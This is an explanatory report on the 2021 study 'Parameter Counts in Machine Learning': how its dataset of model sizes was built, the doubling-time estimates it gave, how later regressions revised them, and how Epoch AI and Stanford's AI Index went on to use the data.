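# "Parameter Counts in Machine Learning" (2021): its data, its growth rates and how they held

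## What the post counted and how the dataset was built

*Parameter Counts in Machine Learning* is a short study of the size of machine learning models, from the first learning programs of the 1950s to the language models of 2021. Jaime Sevilla, Pablo Villalobos and Juan Felipe Cerón posted it in June 2021 on LessWrong, a discussion site with a long-standing interest in AI, and on the Alignment Forum, its sister site for AI safety research. The post came with a public dataset of the sizes of 139 systems, the largest of its kind they knew of. From this dataset, they estimated that model size had doubled every 18 to 24 months since 2000, and that language models had grown much faster starting sometime between 2016 and 2018.

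The data began as a rough spreadsheet. In an earlier LessWrong post, Sevilla had asked readers to help extend it, when it held a little over 100 entries. The aim was to include one system per year from 2000 to 2020 in each main domain (an area of application such as vision, language or games). The work would take an hour a week, and anyone who could compute the size of a convolutional network (a common type of image model) from its description was qualified. After the study was published, Sevilla advertised the project again on the Effective Altruism Forum, inviting volunteers to attend weekly meetings, read papers and record the numbers. Epoch AI, the research organisation that now hosts the study and maintains the successor to its data, was not founded until April 2022, according to its *Epoch Impact Report 2022*. Epoch AI's *Announcing Epoch* lists Sevilla and Villalobos among the seven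 founders.

### What a parameter is

A machine learning model is in effect a long formula with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training changes the parameters a little at a time until the formula's outputs fit the training examples. The parameter count is the model's size. In a neural network, most parameters are weights, which multiply the values passing through the network. The rest are biases, constants that the network adds to the result.

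Raschka (2024), in *Machine Learning Q and AI*, counts the parameters of a small network that sorts images into ten classes. Its first layer is convolutional, meaning it slides a window of 5 by 5 pixels across the image. The image has three channels (for example, one per colour), so each window has 5 × 5 × 3 = 75 weights and one bias, or 76 parameters. The layer has five such windows, each with its own weights and bias, for a total of 380 parameters. The parameters in the other layers are counted the same way.

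| Layer | Calculation | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| First convolutional layer | 5 × (5 × 5 × 3) + 5 | 380 |
| Second convolutional layer | 12 × (3 × 3 × 5) + 12 | 552 |
| Pooling layers, which shrink the image | nothing to train | 0 |
| First fully connected layer | 192 × 128 + 128 | 24,704 |
| Output layer | 128 × 10 + 10 | 1,290 |
| Whole network | | 26,926 |

More than 96% of the parameters are in the two fully connected layers, where a separate weight connects each input to each output. The convolutional layers have only 932 parameters, but the network applies each one at every position in the image, so these layers account for a much larger share of the arithmetic than of the parameters.

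### Why the authors chose size

"Parameter Counts in Machine Learning" first justifies counting parameters with evidence that model size matters for performance, citing *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020). It also uses size as a rough proxy for a model's complexity. Convenience was another reason, since papers often state a parameter count, and where they don't, a reader can usually work it out from the architecture.

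Kaplan and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, trained language models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters and measured their loss, which is a measure of how badly a model predicts text. When neither the data nor the length of training was the bottleneck, the loss $L$ fell with the number of parameters $N$ along a power law:

$$L(N) = \left(\frac{N_c}{N}\right)^{0.076}, \qquad N_c \approx 8.8 \times 10^{13}$$

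Doubling the size of a model multiplies its loss by $2^{-0.076}$, or about 0.95, and a tenfold increase multiplies it by about 0.84. These gains are small, but they continued over a millionfold range of model sizes with no sign of levelling off. The shape of the network had little effect on the loss, even when the ratio of its width to its depth varied by a factor of 40. If that is right, the parameter count captures most of what there is to know about a model's architecture, so it makes sense to collect it.

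Kaplan and colleagues also give a simple formula for the parameter count. Nearly all large language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers with the same design. A transformer with $n$ layers of width $d$ has about $12nd^2$ parameters, not counting the tables that turn words into numbers. In each layer, about $4d^2$ parameters are in the attention part, which relates words to one another, and $8d^2$ are in the feed-forward part. GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, has 48 layers of width 1,600, so the formula gives 1.47 billion parameters.

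The law gives the dataset only limited support, though. Kaplan and colleagues fitted it to one architecture and one body of text, and *Not-Just-Scaling Laws* (2025) cautions that the form and coefficients of such laws can depend on the architecture and the range of sizes. The law gives no reason to think that a parameter in a 1990s statistical model is worth the same as one in a transformer.

### What went in

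Of the 139 systems, 114 date from 2000 or later, so only 25 cover the first half-century. Most of the systems are neural networks for vision, language or games. The rest include statistical models, support vector machines and Bayesian networks.

A system had to be notable to be included, a criterion the authors call subjective. They looked for more than 1,000 citations, prizes such as a paper-of-the-year award, and papers that later work treated as seminal. Sevilla's earlier call for help did not list prizes, but did list an improvement of more than 10% over the previous best system on some metric. Epoch AI's *Epoch Database Guide*, written for the successor database, brings back performance as a criterion and adds significant use. When a paper presented a model in several sizes, the authors recorded the one it treated as the main version, or else the largest. Occasionally they recorded more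 than one, for example when the versions had different tasks.

"Parameter Counts in Machine Learning" acknowledges the resulting biases in its dataset. Academic work is over-represented because information on commercial systems is harder to find. Recent systems and papers in English are also over-represented, while speech recognition, recommender systems and self-driving get little coverage. The authors also favoured systems they found interesting, and papers in which the parameter count was easy to find, "in particular larger models" that developers had built to see how large a model could be.

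That last bias matters most for a study of size. Together with the practice of recording each model's largest version, it probably makes the recent entries larger than the typical model of their time. This is a small problem for estimating the size of the largest published models, but a bigger one for estimating how fast the average model grew. The shortage of commercial systems may have the opposite effect, since some companies were running very large models that they had little reason to write up.

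The dataset surely contained plain errors too. The authors had read hundreds of technical papers and thought it "quite likely" that they had made mistakes. They offered $5 for each mistake found or system added, up to $600 in total.

### Parameters that do unequal work

A dense model, such as OpenAI's 2020 language model GPT-3 with its 175 billion parameters, uses all of its parameters on every input. A mixture-of-experts model has many parallel blocks, called experts, and a small routing component that sends each piece of the input to only one or a few of them. Its size can therefore be given as total parameters or as active parameters, which are the ones it uses on a given input. This design is attractive because the parameter count can rise without slowing the network down. *Bigger, Faster Transformers* describes one example, the 1.6-trillion-parameter Switch Transformer, which William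 Fedus, Barret Zoph and Noam Shazeer built at Google Brain.

Switch and GShard, another Google mixture-of-experts model, were already in the spreadsheet when Sevilla asked for help, and a commenter on LessWrong objected. Both were visible outliers on the graph, and the commenter thought this was because their parameters were "weaker" than those of a dense model. The commenter guessed that Switch used only about 20 billion of its perhaps 1.3 trillion parameters for a given input, or about 1.5%, while GPT-3 can use nearly all of its 175 billion every time. The commenter suggested plotting arithmetic operations instead of parameter counts, or training operations per parameter.

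The authors replied that this made sense, and asked whether the parameters were weaker because Switch stored them at lower precision or because most of the network stayed idle. They also asked what types of parameters would be useful to distinguish. The commenter answered that it was the idleness, and added, as speculation, that mixture-of-experts models seemed to rely more on memorisation. The published study doesn't divide parameters into types. It counts mixture-of-experts models together with other models, with a caveat that they can reach a higher parameter count while using far less compute per parameter.

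The objection is arithmetically correct, but a parameter that isn't used for one input is used for another, and the computer has to store it either way. Total parameters show how much memory a model needs, while active parameters show how much computation it does per input. A dataset that lists only totals is therefore enough to compare memory needs, but it is misleading about computation when it mixes models that use all their parameters on every input with models that use only some.

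Word embeddings are an older case of the same problem. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a word, and a model stores these lists in a table with one row for each word in its vocabulary. Every number in the table is a trainable parameter, but processing a sentence uses only the rows for the words in it. The post attributes the historically large size of language models to parameters that grow with the vocabulary, as in the translation system Hiero (2005) and the embedding model Word2Vec (2013). Part of language models' early lead over vision models in parameter count therefore comes from the number of words in a language.

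Kaplan and colleagues had left embeddings out of $N$ altogether, because the losses of models with different depths fell on a single line only when embeddings were excluded. The dataset therefore counts something slightly different from the $N$ in the law that motivated it. The difference is small for a large transformer such as GPT-2, whose embeddings come to about 82 million parameters, or 5% of the total, but it is large for small models. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024) reports that Kaplan's count falls 8.4% short of the exact count for a model of 902 million parameters, and 93.5% short for a model of 5 million.

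### The largest entry, and a small one

The biggest system in the dataset was a Facebook recommender with 12 trillion parameters, nearly all of them in embeddings. *Software-Hardware Co-design for Fast and Scalable Training of Deep Learning Recommendation Models* (Mudigere, Hao and colleagues, 2021) describes it as one of three models the company used for tasks such as ranking content and predicting clicks. Each row in its embedding tables represents something like a user, post or page. A few of the tables have about ten billion rows and 256 columns each, or some 2.6 trillion parameters per table. For each input, the model reads about 20 rows of a table on average.

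Mudigere and colleagues put the arithmetic involved at only 5 million operations per input. Another of their three models has a fifteenth as many parameters (793 billion) but needs nearly 130 times as many operations (638 million). GPT-3 needs about 350 billion operations for each token (a word or part of a word), at roughly two operations per parameter.

Such tables can also grow quickly. *Persia* (2021), by researchers at the video company Kuaishou and ETH Zürich, appeared five months after the post. It traces the growth of recommenders from a 2016 Google model with 1 billion parameters to a Facebook model with 12 trillion, and presents a training system that its developers tested with up to 100 trillion. Sevilla, Villalobos and Cerón said they had too few recommenders to tell whether such systems had always been large. If they had included more, a chart of the largest model of each year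 might have mostly shown the sizes of embedding tables.

For AlphaZero, DeepMind's program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself, the parameter count is misleading in the other direction. A reader pointed out under the post that AlphaZero had fewer parameters than AlexNet, the 2012 image classifier usually credited with starting the deep learning boom. Yet AlphaZero's training compute, the number of arithmetic operations spent on training, was almost five orders of magnitude greater.

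Other readers tried to explain the gap. One estimated that AlphaZero applies most of its weights at each of the 361 points of a Go board, which takes 722 operations per parameter on each pass through the network, compared with 10 to 15 for AlexNet. That is a factor of about 50, and multiplying by the couple of hundred moves in a game brings it to four orders of magnitude. Another reader stressed that AlphaZero has to produce its own training data, whereas AlexNet's images already existed. AlphaZero runs the network about 800 times to choose a move, or some 160,000 times per game. The two explanations overlap because both include the length of the game, but under either one the extra compute went into running a small network many times.

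The authors were surprised that systems for games were smaller than systems for vision, since playing games seems more complicated. They suggested that a model's size depends on how much it gains from being larger, and that game systems gain less. They may be right, but a small game system can still take a great deal of compute to train, as AlphaZero did, and parameter counts don't measure that.

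Sevilla and Villalobos concede in the post that size is "hardly comparable across domains or even architectures", and they name training compute and training dataset size as arguably better indicators. They turned to compute next, and eight months later *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) presented a dataset of 123 systems with the compute used to train each.

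## The growth rates the post reported and how they were re-estimated

A quantity that grows exponentially always takes the same time to double, however large it already is. If the doubling time is $T$ months, then in $t$ months the quantity grows by a factor of

$$2^{t/T}$$

Researchers also state growth in orders of magnitude (OOMs, or factors of ten) per year. One doubling is $\log_{10} 2 \approx 0.301$ OOMs, so a doubling time of $T$ months means growth of $0.301 \times 12/T \approx 3.61/T$ OOMs per year. With a doubling time of 18 months, for example, models grow by a factor of $2^{12/18} \approx 1.59$ per year, or 0.20 OOMs. Over 18 years they double 12 times, growing by a factor of 4,096. With a doubling time of 24 months, they double only nine times in the same period, growing by a factor of 512.

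### Estimates made by eye

Sevilla, Villalobos and Cerón called their growth rates an "eyeball estimate" of the slope on their graph. They put the doubling time at 18 to 24 months in all domains from 2000 until some point between 2016 and 2018. They thought language models grew much faster after that. They gave the faster doubling time as 4 to 8 months in two places in the post and as 3 to 5 months in a third. Epoch AI's current copy of the post still has both figures.

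Over three years, a doubling time of 4 to 8 months means growth by a factor of 23 to 512, while a doubling time of 3 to 5 months means growth by a factor of about 150 to 4,096.

The mismatch may come from a mistake in the graph. A reader on LessWrong doubted the trend lines, especially those for games and the mixed category "other", because they didn't look like the best fits and seemed to give a lot of weight to the large recent models. The reader guessed that the fit measured its errors in parameters instead of in the logarithm of parameters. The authors agreed and explained that the plotting library Altair fits an exponential curve to the raw values by default, whereas they needed a straight line through the logarithms.

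Both methods minimize the sum of squared errors, but they measure errors differently. On raw values, a prediction of GPT-3's size that is off by 1% has an error of 1.75 billion parameters. Predicting 1 billion parameters for a model that has 100 million is a tenfold mistake, but the error is only 0.9 billion, which counts about a quarter as much once squared. On logarithms, the error depends only on the ratio of predicted to actual size, so the tenfold mistake counts far more than the 1% one.

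Altair's *Regression*, a page of the library's documentation, gives the exponential curve as $y = ae^{bx}$ and the method as ordinary least squares. The underlying code is slightly different. Socket's *vega-statistics* lists one version of the statistics package that Altair draws on, and there the exponential fit does take logarithms, but then weights each squared error by the raw value. It minimises

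$$\sum_i y_i \,(\ln y_i - \ln a - b x_i)^2$$

where $y_i$ is the size of model $i$ and $x_i$ its date. The authors may have used another version, but the effect is much the same. Under this formula, the Facebook recommender with 12 trillion parameters weighs as much as 69 copies of GPT-3, or 120,000 models with 100 million parameters each. A trend line for any group that included it would depend on little else.

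The authors fixed the graphs and said they had updated their estimates to match. They never explained the mismatch, but perhaps they changed the rate for language models in two places and overlooked the third. If so, 4 to 8 months is probably the corrected figure, because Sevilla and colleagues gave only that figure when they cited the result in 2022.

### Average models and record models

Another commenter asked for a graph of only the models that were the largest in their domain when they appeared. The commenter argued that a trend line through these models would predict the size of the largest model in a given year, whereas one through all notable models predicts the average size.

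The two trends would have the same slope if the scatter around the average stayed constant and the dataset had the same number of systems from each year. But it has far more recent systems than old ones, and the largest of thirty systems is usually larger than the largest of three. Records would therefore rise somewhat faster than the average even if nothing else changed.

Sevilla liked the suggestion but warned that a single early outlier can completely alter a trend fitted to records. Training compute later provided an example. Sevilla and colleagues fitted a trend to the fewer than ten models that set compute records from 2016 to 2022. They describe a doubling time of one year (their table has 8.5 months) when they include AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, two versions of DeepMind's Go program, and 7.5 months when they leave them out. AlphaGo Zero set such a high record in 2017 that GPT-3,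 three years later, used only 1.5 times as much compute.

The post's rates describe typical notable models, so simply extending them won't predict the size of the largest model in a future year, and the obvious alternative is unreliable.

### Deep learning without a jump in size

The authors drew two conclusions about the history of the field, and thought their data gave "weak support" to both. One was that machine learning had been improving steadily and overtook the other methods around 2012. They inferred that the deep learning revolution, which began around the time of AlexNet, was not due to an algorithmic improvement, because they saw no jump in model size in any domain in 2011–2012 and growth seemed to continue at about the same pace.

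This argument has two premises: that there was no jump, and that an algorithmic breakthrough would have caused one.

The evidence for the first is weak. Rohin Shah, a DeepMind researcher, called the post's graph "fairly noisy and hard to interpret" in his weekly Alignment Newsletter. The dataset has few systems from before 2010, and too few in each domain around 2011 to rule out, say, a threefold jump.

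Still, earlier systems suggest that the premise is true, since AlexNet was not unusually large for its time. Sevilla and colleagues point out that models at least as large had existed since the early 2000s, and that one from 2009 had 100 million parameters. Networks of similar depth had existed since 2010, with up to nine hidden layers compared with AlexNet's eight. Researchers had also been training convolutional networks on graphics chips since 2006.

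The other premise is the bigger problem, because an algorithmic improvement can make the same number of parameters more useful without changing a graph of model sizes. If anything, the early large models point the other way. If models as large as AlexNet existed for a decade without setting off a boom, something other than size was missing, and it could have been better algorithms, more data or faster hardware. The steady growth in size is evidence against the idea that deep learning succeeded because models suddenly became bigger, but it is hardly evidence about algorithms.

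The authors also asked whether other metrics would show a difference between the periods before and after deep learning. Sevilla and colleagues found one in training compute, which they estimate doubled every 21.3 months from 1952 to 2010 and every 5.7 months from 2010 to 2022. The earlier rate is roughly in line with Moore's law (the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years). The growth rate changed, but they found no visible jump in the level of compute, and the results barely change if the new period starts in 2012 instead. The earlier rate is based on only 19 systems, but its 95% confidence interval of 17 to 29 months is well above the later one of 4 to 9 months.

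If model sizes kept doubling every 18 to 24 months while compute doubled every 5.7 months, compute per parameter grew about threefold each year. Developers must have spent the extra compute on more data, more passes over the same data, architectures that use each parameter more often, or, for games, more self-play. So the authors' description of deep learning as "more of a natural continuation of existing tendencies" may fit model size, but it doesn't fit compute. Cheaper hardware and larger budgets could also explain the faster growth in compute, so whether there was an algorithmic break remains open.

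### The acceleration in language models

The authors also concluded that language models started growing much faster at some point between 2016 and 2018. Early in the post they write that "returns to scale must have increased", meaning that making a model larger now improved it more than before. They are more careful in their list of open questions, where they ask whether the cause was purely social, as people realised the advantages of larger models, whether new architectures such as the transformer made the faster growth possible, or whether something else was responsible.

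Shah proposed a mostly social explanation in a comment under the post. Around 2018, after seeing the transformer, GPT-2 and Google's language model BERT, industry labs realised that language models would be the next major development and moved their largest experiments from games to language. Something similar may have happened in games a few years earlier, after DeepMind's DQN learned to play Atari games, though there are fewer data points.

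Shah also suggested that the jump might not be specific to language. The biggest experiments were in vision from 2012 to 2015, in games from 2015 to 2019 and in language after that, and the compute behind them may have grown smoothly. But game-playing systems such as AlphaZero have very few parameters for the compute they use, so the size of the largest model would have stalled for a few years and jumped when the biggest experiments moved to language.

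Shah acknowledged that the explanation fails for vision, where AlexNet should have set off a similar jump in model size. Shah guessed that vision researchers were tied to a fixed set of images, ImageNet, which limited how large a network could usefully be. Another commenter noted that convolutional networks reuse each weight many times, so growth in vision would show up more in compute than in parameters.

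The compute data partly support Shah. Sevilla and colleagues found that a separate group of models appeared in late 2015, starting with AlphaGo, that used 10 to 100 times more compute than the rest. This group's compute then doubled about every 10 months. They first picked these models by eye and set the threshold afterwards, and they say other interpretations are possible. But if the group is real, companies started spending heavily on a game, and parameter counts surged only when they turned to language. This would also mean that compute did not grow as smoothly as Shah assumed.

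Compute for language models doubled every 4.8 months from 2009 to 2022, a trend the authors describe as fairly consistent. This fits less well with the idea that labs moved their biggest experiments into language around 2018, because compute for language models should have jumped then too. But with only 36 language models over 13 years, such a jump would be easy to miss.

Both explanations are probably partly right. Labs may have moved to language because transformers gained more from being larger, in which case the returns to scale increased and priorities changed as a result.

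### The 2022 regressions

A year after the post, *Machine Learning Model Sizes and the Parameter Gap* (Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues, 2022) replaced the post's by-eye estimates with regressions on the logarithm of model size. By then the dataset had grown to 238 systems. In the table below, R² is the share of the variation in log size that a model's date explains.

| Period | Models | Number | OOMs per year | Doubling time | R² |
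|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1952–2018 | all | 109 | 0.1 | 39.1 months | 0.62 |
| 2018–2022 | all, as a single trend | 129 | 0.9 | 4.2 months | 0.31 |
| 2018–2022 | below 20 billion parameters | 102 | 0.5 | 8 months | 0.25 |
| 2018–2022 | above 70 billion parameters | 27 | 0 | no trend | 0.00 |

The regressions confirm that growth sped up and date the change to mid-2018, at the late end of the post's range. Growth also sped up outside language. Before 2018 every domain grew at about 0.1 OOMs per year. Afterwards language and the mixed category "other" grew fastest, vision grew at a moderate pace, and games slowed down. Growth in compute had sped up about three years earlier. Villalobos and colleagues suggest, much as Shah did, that the later speed-up in parameters came from a shift in interest to language models, which have many parameters for the compute they use.

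The two estimates for the period after 2018, 4.2 and 8 months, roughly match the ends of the post's range of 4 to 8 months for language models. The match is weaker confirmation than it looks, because the regressions cover all domains, not just language. A model's date also accounts for less than a third of the variation in size, so individual models could be far above or below the trend.

The doubling time of 39.1 months is longer than the post's 18 to 24 months, but the two figures cover different periods. At 39.1 months per doubling, sizes would have doubled about 20 times in the 66 years from 1952 to 2018. Doubling every 18 to 24 months from 2000 to 2018 would account for 9 to 12 of those doublings. That leaves 8 to 11 for the 48 years before 2000, or one every four to six years. Both figures would be correct if growth was that slow before 2000, when there were few systems and little computing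 power.

The methods also differ, since Sevilla, Villalobos and Cerón judged the slope by eye, while the regression fits a single line to the 109 systems from 1952 to 2018. Villalobos and colleagues treated a large 2014 version of Word2Vec, with about 10 billion parameters, as an outlier. Including a point that high so near the end of the period would have made the trend steeper. They didn't publish a separate fit for 2000 to 2018, so their results are compatible with the post's doubling time of 18 to 24 months but don't confirm it.

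### The parameter gap

The last two rows of the table divide the recent models by size because very few language models from 2020 to 2022 had between 20 and 70 billion parameters, while many had fewer and a good number had more. Villalobos and colleagues call this the parameter gap and credit Derek Jones with noticing it first.

Their preferred reading is that the models below the gap continued the older trend at a faster rate, while those above it formed a new group that showed no growth. For the 27 models in the upper group, Villalobos and colleagues report a doubling time of 209 months in the paper and minus 14.2 months in their web summary. Neither number is meaningful, because a doubling time is 3.61 divided by the growth rate, and when that rate is close to zero, a tiny change in it can greatly change the result or flip its sign. Language models above the gap appeared to shrink over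 time, but only because of two early mixture-of-experts models, Switch and GShard, without which the trend is flat.

If this reading is right, much of the growth behind the 4.2-month figure was a single jump. GPT-3, released in 2020, was ten times larger than any earlier language model, and the models that followed it were of similar size. But dividing models by size before fitting a trend pushes both slopes towards zero. A group that stops at 20 billion parameters excludes any larger model, and a group that starts at 70 billion excludes the smaller models of every year. The true rate below the gap may therefore be faster than one doubling every 8 months, and the upper group's trend may be less flat than it looks. The authors warn of overfitting because they split a small sample by both date and size.

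To check whether the gap could be due to chance, they modelled the logarithm of size as a straight line over time plus random noise. They simulated 238 models with the same dates as the real ones, measured the widest gap between two groups of at least ten models, and repeated this 10,000 times. The probability of a gap as wide as the real one was about 1 in 100,000 for all models, but 0.02 for language models alone and 0.23 for the category "other". The language figure is more relevant because the gap is mostly among language models, and it is much weaker evidence, especially for a pattern that people had noticed before anyone tested it. The simulation also assumes one steady trend, even though the same paper finds a sharp change in 2018.

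The range wasn't empty. Anthropic had a 52-billion-parameter model that didn't meet the inclusion criteria, and Google's PaLM had a 62-billion-parameter version that the dataset left out because it records only the largest model from each paper. The authors accept this but still find it surprising that so few papers had their largest model in this range.

They favour two explanations, one of which is technical. With the usual methods, developers can train a model of up to about 20 billion parameters on a single computing node, a machine with 8 or 16 graphics chips. Beyond that, they have to split the model across several nodes, which takes a lot of engineering work. This work is much the same for a model of 40 billion parameters as for a larger one, so a developer who has done it may as well build something much bigger. However, the practitioners they contacted didn't describe this threshold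 as a major factor in their decisions.

The other explanation is competition. Anyone who wanted to beat GPT-3 at generating text needed a model of about its size or larger, or a new idea, and everyone else worked on different problems with much smaller models. The list of models fits this well, since most of those above the gap set new records in generating English or Chinese text, while those below it were notable for other things, such as new algorithms or work in Arabic or Japanese. A point against it is that Word2Vec was also ten times larger than its predecessors, and no gap followed. The authors think competition is the best-supported explanation, but aren't confident that it explains the whole gap.

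They expected the gap to disappear within a couple of years. It had already narrowed from one order of magnitude to 0.54 orders of magnitude by 2022, when the research collective EleutherAI released GPT-NeoX-20B. EleutherAI told them it had stopped at 20 billion parameters because a model of that size can still run on a single graphics chip.

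## Who used the data and the growth figures

Some later authors cited the post itself, for its growth rates or for the data behind its graphs. Others, often with much larger audiences, used the database that grew out of the post and credited Epoch AI.

### Citations of the post

Sevilla and colleagues cited the post in their 2022 paper on training compute, which shares two authors with it. They wrote that the post found a doubling time of 18 to 24 months "in all application domains from 2000 to 2021". In the copy of the post that Epoch AI hosts, however, that period ends at 2016–2018.

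The paper on compute gives the faster rate for language models in its next sentence, so the slip matters only for the other domains. The post gave no separate rate for those domains after 2018, and the 2022 regressions showed that their growth had changed too. The paper also doesn't mention that the 18 to 24 months was estimated by eye.

Rohin Shah's planned summary for the Alignment Newsletter included the warning about noise and both historical conclusions (no jump in 2012, and a jump for language models between 2016 and 2018) but left out the growth rates.

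The oddest case is the paper on the parameter gap, in which Villalobos and colleagues write that, to their knowledge, "there are no previous studies on trends in model size" across architectures, although Villalobos and Sevilla had posted one a year earlier. They mention earlier efforts to gather data on model size, but perhaps they didn't count by-eye estimates in a forum post as a study. Their section on previous work omits the earlier doubling time of 18 to 24 months, so readers can't compare the new rates with the old ones there.

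### Parameters and training data

Ben Adlam, a machine learning researcher, used the data in a plot called *SOTA models over time*. It shows each system's parameter count against the size of its training set, a comparison the post had not attempted. Both axes are logarithmic, and colours show the year. The plot credits the post for its data, but the post listed training set size only as something its authors wanted to add, so Adlam probably used a later version of the spreadsheet or added those figures separately.

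Maloney, Roberts and Sully (2022), in *A Solvable Model of Neural Scaling Laws*, took up the observation and thanked Adlam for it. They wanted to explain why the loss of language models falls along power laws like those of Kaplan and colleagues. In their simplified mathematical model, the data has a very long list of features, each a little less important than the one before. Each extra training example helps the model learn about one more feature, and the model needs one more parameter to represent it. If only the number of parameters or only the amount of data grows, the loss eventually stops falling because the other becomes the bottleneck, so it is best to increase both in proportion.

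In a footnote, Maloney and colleagues describe the post's dataset as "strong evidence" that skilled practitioners have always worked this way. They report that a straight line fits the logarithms of training set size $T$ and parameter count $N$, with a slope very close to one:

$$\log T = a + b \log N, \qquad b \approx 1$$

A slope of one means that a model with ten times the parameters had, on average, ten times the training data. The constant $a$ sets the ratio between the two numbers, so they need not be equal. A commenter under the post later described the finding as a nearly perfect 1:1 ratio, which is a stronger claim than the slope supports.

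It is also weaker evidence about what practitioners were doing than the footnote suggests. Model size and training set size both grew enormously between 1952 and 2021. If each grows exponentially, plotting one against the other on logarithmic axes gives a straight line whose slope is the ratio of their growth rates, even if no developer considered one when choosing the other. So a slope near one shows that models and training sets grew at about the same pace. Showing that developers matched data to model size would require comparing systems from the same few years, preferably within one domain, since a training example may be an image in one system and a word in another.

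The pattern does help explain the rise in compute per parameter, though. For a model trained on one pass through its data, training compute is roughly proportional to $N \times T$. If $T$ grows in proportion to $N$, compute grows as $N^2$ and doubles in half the time that $N$ does. With sizes doubling every 18 to 24 months, compute would double every 9 to 12 months. The measured doubling time for compute since 2010 was 5.7 months, so larger training sets can explain only part of the rise.

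### From 139 systems to more than 3,700

By July 2022, the dataset had grown from 139 systems to 238 (237 in the web summary by Villalobos and colleagues). Some additions may have come from volunteers Sevilla had invited on the Effective Altruism Forum. Sevilla and colleagues also added parts of three existing collections, with permission: Akronomicon, a leaderboard of large models; Computer Progress, which recorded performance and training compute on common benchmarks; and AI Tracker, which covered what modern models could do.

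Sevilla and colleagues also asked users to cite the enlarged dataset under a new title, *Parameter, Compute and Data Trends in Machine Learning*, with nine authors instead of the post's three. Anyone who did so credited the data without naming the post, which may be one reason the post disappeared from later credits.

The database then moved to Epoch AI, which the paper on the parameter gap lists as an affiliation for all six of its authors. Epoch AI later announced that the database contained over 700 notable models and traced it back to the dataset "first introduced in 2021". Epoch AI's staff had collected or edited data for more than 400 systems, and in six months they had added 240 language models and 170 estimates of training compute.

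The announcement illustrates the growth in size with Minerva, a Google language model with 540 billion parameters. Switch and the Facebook recommender were larger, but comparing their total parameter counts with a dense model's would have been misleading. The announcement wrongly says that training datasets had grown "by billions of times". Its own figures, a rise from 200 thousand words to 1.9 trillion, give a factor of 9.5 million.

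Epoch AI was tracking over 3,700 models by 2026, according to Our World in Data's *Computation used to train notable AI models*. For each model, Epoch AI records details such as the publication date, developer, parameter count, size of the training data and training compute. Only some of these models are marked as notable, so the total isn't comparable with the post's 139, the 238 of 2022 or the later 700, which counted only notable models.

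The test for notability changed too. In 2022, a system could qualify by being deployed in an important context, such as a widely used search engine or translation program. The 2026 version requires more than a million monthly users. This rule is clearer but favours consumer products. Few research systems from before the internet could have met it, so older systems have to qualify through citations, performance or historical importance.

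### Stanford's AI Index

Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI publishes an annual report on the state of AI. Its *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2023* used Epoch's database to chart parameter counts since 1950, once by sector (such as industry and academia) and once by domain. The chart by domain covers only language, vision and games, so it leaves out recommender systems.

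The charts credit "Epoch, 2022", and the text links to Epoch's spreadsheet. The appendix refers to Epoch's page on compute trends for the criteria Epoch used to choose the systems. None of these passages cites the 2021 post. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024* (2024) continued the chart by sector, starting in 2003, and its section on parameters also credits Epoch without citing the post. The 2025 edition continued the series.

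The 2023 edition says that the increase in parameters has been "particularly sharp since the early 2010s", and the 2024 edition says much the same. This conflicts with the dataset builders' own analyses. Sevilla, Villalobos and Cerón saw no change of pace in 2011–2012, and in the 2022 regressions the acceleration begins in mid-2018. Stanford HAI gives no fitted rates for parameter counts, so the date probably comes from looking at the chart. It may also reflect training compute, which began growing faster around 2010.

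Both editions also attribute the growth to more complex tasks, more data, better hardware and the proven performance of larger models. The post had left open the cause of the faster growth in language models, which a chart of model sizes can't show.

The 2023 edition separately compares large language and multimodal models (which handle more than one kind of input, such as text and images). Its steering committee picked the models by hand and may have missed some. Stanford HAI says their median size was growing exponentially, and gives the example of GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters in February 2019, and PaLM, with 540 billion in April 2022. That is a 360-fold increase in 38 months, or one doubling every 4.5 months, which is within the post's range of 4 to 8 months for language models.

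But the result depends heavily on the starting point. From GPT-3 in May 2020 to PaLM, the parameter count grew by a factor of only 3.1 in 23 months, or one doubling every 14 months. Most of the growth between GPT-2 and PaLM had happened by the time GPT-3 appeared.

The AI Index also used the database to compare industry with academia, which the post had not attempted. The 2023 edition found that academia released most of the notable systems until 2014, when industry took the lead. In 2022, industry released 32 and academia three. If the post's bias towards academic work persisted in the database, industry's lead in 2022 was even larger than these counts. The same bias could also have created some of academia's apparent lead before 2014.

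### Other users and the post's caveats

Epoch AI's announcement lists The Economist, Time and Our World in Data among the publications that had used its data, along with research from Anthropic and the Brookings Institution. Our World in Data, which publishes charts on global trends, presents the parameter counts to general readers in *Parameters in notable artificial intelligence systems* (2026).

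The original team repeated the warning about biased selection more faithfully than other users of the data did. Villalobos and colleagues strengthened it, writing that the data could only give reliable information on the last decade because 80% of their systems dated from after 2010. This casts doubt on their own trend line for 1952 to 2018, and on any chart that begins in the 1950s.

The 2024 AI Index warns more mildly that some models may be missing, but says the dataset can still show trends "in relative terms". That would be true if the gaps were random, or at least stayed the same over time. But Epoch AI kept adding models unevenly, as when it added 240 language models in six months. The 2023 edition counted 38 notable systems for 2022, while the 2024 edition counted 89 for 2023. Some of this increase must be real, but some may come from more thorough searching. Stanford HAI warns that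 additions to the database can change the yearly counts between editions. New entries can also change a trend in model size if they are larger or smaller than the old ones.

The caveat about mixture-of-experts models was preserved less well. In their sections on parameter trends, neither the 2023 nor the 2024 edition separates total from active parameters. The 2024 edition adds that models with more parameters "typically outperform those with fewer", which isn't a safe rule for a chart that combines every kind of system.

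Later users took up the post's point that other measures may matter more than size, at least for compute. Both editions of the AI Index chart compute right after parameters. Our World in Data charts it separately and uses colour to show whether the developer reported a figure or Epoch AI estimated it. For the 2024 edition of the AI Index, Epoch AI also estimated training costs from the type and number of chips, how heavily developers used them and for how long. It estimated that GPT-4 cost about $78 million to train.

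## How the growth rates compare with model sizes since 2021

"Parameter Counts in Machine Learning" does not predict how large models would become or when. In the copy that Epoch AI hosts, the captions of both charts stop at 2021, and the open questions include how long the current rates would last. Sevilla, Villalobos and Cerón hoped their data would help forecasters, so this report uses their growth rates to calculate the projections below, which they did not make themselves.

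### Extrapolating from GPT-3

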